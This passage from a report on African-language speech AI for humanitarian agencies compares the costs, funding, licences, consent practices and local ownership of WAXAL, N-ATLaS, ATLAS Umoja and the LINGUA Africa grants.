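Open-source software has no licence fee, but someone has to install, document and repair it. Mandefro concludes that for many NGOs this work can cost as much as a commercial licence or more, though the case studies give no figures.

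Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 one-minute calls a month, or 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed $1 an hour, a commercial transcription service would cost $2,000 a year. Running a free model might take a quarter of an engineer's time ($10,000) and a server ($2,000), however many calls come in. If *F* is this fixed cost and *p* the commercial price per hour, the free model becomes cheaper above

$$h = \frac{F}{p} = \frac{12{,}000}{1} = 12{,}000 \text{ hours a year}$$

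which is six times the hotline's traffic.

This comparison assumes that a commercial service covers the language. Where none does, organisations have to pay to maintain a tool or go without one. KoboToolbox, a survey tool that more than 1,000 organisations use, supports 80 languages, but not Lingala, Alur or Rohingya. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Collective action on localised humanitarian AI*, a July 2026 webinar, Tino Kreutzer of Kobo said that users can't add a language to a closed model. Kobo is therefore installing Meta's Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition model that it can retrain. It already runs an open language model on its own servers to translate transcripts, so the data never goes to another company.

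The choice of model affects that cost. *WaxalNet* compared two small versions of Omnilingual ASR in 19 African languages. The version with a language model attached had an average word error rate (WER) of 31.5%, against 35.0% for the simpler one. But on one processor thread, it would need four to five minutes to transcribe a one-minute message, while the simpler version would need 15 seconds. *WaxalNet* also trained a single model for all 19 languages. It used about a fifth of the computing that 19 separate models did, and its WER was 0.7 points higher. A small organisation would probably accept that loss to have one model to update instead of 19.

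### Technology companies: WAXAL

Google paid for and organised the WAXAL speech collection, and African universities and companies recorded the speech between 2021 and 2024. These partners led the work and kept ownership of their recordings. At launch, Google's *Introducing WAXAL* reported 21 languages and 11,000 hours of speech, of which 1,250 were transcribed. *WAXAL* gives newer figures of 27 languages and more than 14,100 hours, with 2,340 transcribed. The choice of languages seems to have followed the choice of partners. For example, Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana each covered five languages for speech recognition.

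Other researchers have already used WAXAL to train more than 100 models, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University Africa. The best had a word error rate (WER) of 11% in Luganda but 69% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. The same Luganda model had a WER of 51% on a different set of recordings, in which people read sentences aloud. WAXAL gives developers data to build with, but somebody else has to turn it into a service.

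### Governments and telecoms: ATLAS Umoja AI

In July 2026 the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, launched ATLAS Umoja AI with ministries from Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and four companies. According to GSMA (2026), the members will share datasets, expertise and good practice. The announcement doesn't give a budget or list any languages, so for now the initiative is mostly an agreement to cooperate.

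It takes over from a GSMA project with six large mobile operators. That project produced CommonLingua, the small language identifier, and a Swahili model that can reason in Swahili rather than translating from English. Techpoint Africa's *New GSMA report shows how Africa's top mobile operators are building AI* (2026) calls the Swahili model "already live", but its only evidence is a demonstration at a trade fair in March.

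Mobile operators have phone lines, customers and billing systems, which research groups lack. But GSMA's *The African AI Language Models project* lists the principle "Scale only if viable", and leaves it to later research to work out how the models will earn money. Under that principle, an operator has little reason to support a language with few paying customers.

The most developed product from ATLAS Umoja's members is N-ATLaS, which the startup Awarri built with the Nigerian government and released in September 2025. It includes speech recognisers and a language model for Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian English. TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025) reports that thousands of people in a government training programme recorded their voices for it, and that the funding details are opaque.

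Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM* reports that human raters gave the language model 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yorùbá. The Hausa score comes from only 140 ratings. Awarri released the model for developers, so ordinary users can't try it in an app. No company offers it as an online service on Hugging Face, so an agency would have to host it itself. Its 8 billion weights need 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

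### Donors and research communities: LINGUA Africa

The Masakhane African Languages Hub grew out of a network of African language researchers. It runs a grant programme called LINGUA Africa with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org (Google's charitable arm). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. About 3% of all applications succeeded.

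Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists winning projects that cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, including Tanzanian Sign Language, four dialects of Hausa, and Tjwao and Doma, two little-supported languages of southern Africa. Of the 26 lead organisations, 21 are listed as being in Africa. Not all the money goes to local groups, as the winners include the World Health Organization's office in Kenya and World Food Program USA.

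Projects that create data can get up to about $50,000 in cash, enough for roughly 145 to 500 hours of transcribed speech at the costs estimated earlier. Projects that deploy a tool can get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits. The credits are for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, so when they run out, a grantee must start paying one of these companies or move its tool elsewhere.

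| | Google's WAXAL | Governments and telecoms | LINGUA Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Google | Ministries, operators and startups; amounts not announced | Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org |
| Control | Partners own the recordings, and anyone may reuse them | The Nigerian government and Awarri for N-ATLaS; unclear for ATLAS Umoja | Each grantee, which must publish open resources |
| Languages | 27, mostly in the partners' regions | Mainly Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá | More than 50, proposed by applicants |
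| Delivered so far | A large speech dataset | N-ATLaS, CommonLingua and a Swahili demonstration | Grants awarded in August 2026, so no results yet |

The three sources of support overlap. Google's charitable arm also funds LINGUA Africa, and N-ATLaS is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3. TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages* reports that Awarri relies on cloud services from Amazon and Google. An agency that chooses a government's or donor's model may therefore still depend on large technology companies.

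All three can also miss the same language. Kanuri has millions of speakers in a region with a long-running humanitarian crisis, but it is not among WAXAL's 19 transcribed languages, the N-ATLaS languages or those covered by the 26 grants. The Kanuri recordings from north-eastern Nigeria came from CLEAR Global's pilot. Aid donors may therefore do most good by funding work on crisis-area languages that lack the support of a national government or a large market.

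### Open or restricted data

WAXAL's speech-recognition data has a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they credit its creators. The partners still own their recordings, but they can't withdraw this permission from people who follow the terms. A foreign company could therefore build a paid Luganda service from the recordings without having to pay the speakers.

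Supporters of open licences can point to the 100 models that appeared within months of WAXAL's release, many built by African researchers without having to ask permission. Restrictions may also hurt small developers most, because large companies can afford to collect their own recordings. The case for open licences is weaker for small languages, where few speakers can build models and there may be only one good collection of recordings.

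N-ATLaS has a more restrictive licence. Any organisation, including a charity, may use it free for up to 1,000 active users in any 30 days, and above that it needs a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry. AprendIA, the chatbot for teachers in north-eastern Nigeria, has reached 4,700 users, so a similar service built on N-ATLaS would probably need a commercial licence, while a wealthy foreign firm with 900 users would not. A limit based on the organisation's income or purpose would be fairer, though harder to check.

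The licence gives control to the government and a company, not to the people whose voices are in the data. Under a community licence, the speakers or a body they choose would approve each use. The Lakota partners want something similar for their archive. Seeking approval causes delays, though. A developer who needs data in 20 languages might have to negotiate with 20 communities, and would probably leave some out. Someone also has to answer these requests for years, which adds to maintenance costs.

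LINGUA Africa requires the projects it funds to contribute openly licensed resources. This requirement suits recordings of textbook sentences better than some of the funded work, which includes legal help for women and girls in Malawi and speech tools "Powered by Humanitarian Community Feedback". When people complain about food aid, they are not agreeing to have their voices published. The projects could meet the requirement by releasing models or staged recordings and keeping the real calls private.

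### Consent, pay and withdrawal

People can't consent freely if they think refusing will harm them. In a displacement camp, residents may fear losing their rations if they refuse to record their voices for the agency that distributes food. A separate organisation should do the recording and explain that aid does not depend on it. Trainees in a government programme, like those who recorded for N-ATLaS, may feel similar pressure, though there is no evidence that anyone forced them.

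Consent also has to cover later uses. Someone who agrees to record their voice for a health hotline may object if the recording is also used to train a call-centre product or clone their voice. An open licence permits uses that nobody can list in advance, and the consent form should state this.

The pay is often poor, even for experts. For *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed 81 people who work on language technology for less-resourced languages. More than 67% had at least once gone without proper credit, such as pay or authorship. Some had been offered company merchandise for months of work, and others were told that helping their language should be reward enough. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But most respondents were researchers, and villagers who record sentences usually have less power to bargain, so they may be treated worse.

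Withdrawing consent becomes harder with each reuse. Downloaded copies are hard to recall, and models trained on a recording keep what they learned from it unless someone retrains them without it. If a Luganda speaker withdrew from WAXAL, every model trained on the Luganda data would in principle need retraining. Projects can reduce the problem by asking users for contact details before a download, as Awarri does for N-ATLaS, and telling them when a speaker withdraws. This still depends on users cooperating.

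### Recordings of people in danger

Removing names does not make speech anonymous, because a neighbour may recognise the voice and software can match it to another recording. WAXAL has 5,021 speakers in 19 languages, an average of about 264 per language, and lists each speaker's gender and age bracket. If there were five age brackets, each combination of gender and age would have about 26 speakers per language. In a small town, the accent and a few personal details could be enough to identify a speaker.

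WAXAL's speakers described pictures, so most of what they said is probably harmless. But a complaint to a hotline in a war zone may reveal where the caller lives, who attacked them or which side they support. An agency that uses such calls to test a speech recogniser should limit who can listen, delete the audio once staff have transcribed it, and remove names and places from the text. When the risk is high, it is safer to test with staged calls.

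Moving the recordings to a local server does not always make them safer. A local organisation may know the risks better than a company abroad, but soldiers or officials can enter its office and demand the files. The safest location depends on whom the speakers fear, so the agency should ask them.

Some communities refuse or limit data collection, as with the recordings of dead speakers of Kanien'kéha. Ousidhoum and colleagues warn developers not to assume that people want the tools researchers plan for them. A language may lack a dataset because it was neglected or because its speakers chose to keep it out. The agency still has to serve those speakers, for example through interpreters.

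It can be hard to know who speaks for a community. Elders may refuse a project that would let women report violence without going through them, or a leader may agree on behalf of people who would rather not take part. A sensible rule is to require both the community's agreement and the individual's before publishing recordings. This rule need not apply to a private hotline, because a woman who chooses to call it does not publish anything about her community.

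### Does localised AI advance aid localisation?

At the July webinar, Mandefro set out five layers of localised AI, from the language a tool uses to who owns it. The table applies them to the programmes above.

| Layer | Question | WAXAL | N-ATLaS | LINGUA Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Does the AI speak it, and are training and support in it too? | Data only | Yes, but weak in Yorùbá | Planned |
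| Access | Does it work on the channels and connections people have? | Not a service | Developers only | Planned in some projects |
| Data | Whose reality does it reflect? | Local speakers describing everyday topics | Nigerian sources, plus machine-translated text | Planned, with a focus on local health, farming and schools |
| Governance | Who sets the rules? | Partners led collection | The Nigerian government | Grantees, under the funders' open-licence condition |
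| Ownership | Who decides, and who holds the AI after the project ends? | Partners own the recordings | The government and Awarri, with Meta's model underneath | Unclear after the grants end |

Projects find it easiest to work on language and data. Giving people access is harder. In Nigeria, where broadband penetration was just under 50% in 2025, it would require phone services as well as apps. Governance often goes no further than an organisation's own policies. In Egypt, for example, 20 NGOs each wrote their own ethical plan for AI. Mandefro notes that nobody has settled whether the developer, the aid organisation or the funder is responsible when a tool causes harm.

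Ownership is the hardest part of localisation to achieve, even in the webinar's examples. One was a Nigerian platform where survivors of violence can report anonymously and learn what happened next. The other was a Ugandan tool in which a person reviews every output. Both are good practice, but neither example shows who will own the tool when the project ends.

A tool can reach several of these layers without advancing aid localisation, and could even set it back. An agency in Geneva that can use a tool to read complaints in Kanuri may decide it no longer needs the local group that used to collect them. N-ATLaS gives Nigerians more control, but that control goes to a ministry and a company rather than the country's aid groups.

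English-language tools may sometimes help local organisations more than local-language ones. Ivan Toga, a Ugandan quoted by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, wants AI that speaks "the language of the donor and the language of the village". A small NGO whose staff already speak the village language may gain most from help with grant proposals in English. In a January 2026 survey of 1,729 people in 120 countries, 95% used AI tools, and daily use was highest in Kenya (65%), Sudan (60%) and Bangladesh (59%). A survey about AI probably attracts people who use it, so the true rates are likely lower. There is no evidence yet that these tools have brought local organisations more money.

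Some people at the webinar hoped that local builders could do for AI what volunteers did for maps. OpenStreetMap began when commercial maps of many places were blank, and aid workers now rely on it. But correcting a model takes data, an engineer and computing time, whereas a volunteer can correct a street on a map in a few minutes. A locally owned model therefore needs a steady income as well as volunteers.

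Funders can plan for this before a project starts. Deogratius Kiggudde of the Upanzi Network at Carnegie Mellon University Africa asks them to budget for year three as well as the demonstration, and to change procurement rules so that institutions can hire local builders. The contract should name the organisation that will take over, and pay its staff to run the tool alongside the developers from the first year. It should also transfer the recordings, the model's weights, the server accounts and the phone number, because without the number a local group would have to find its callers again. If nobody can take over, the contract should specify who will delete the recordings and where callers can go for help.
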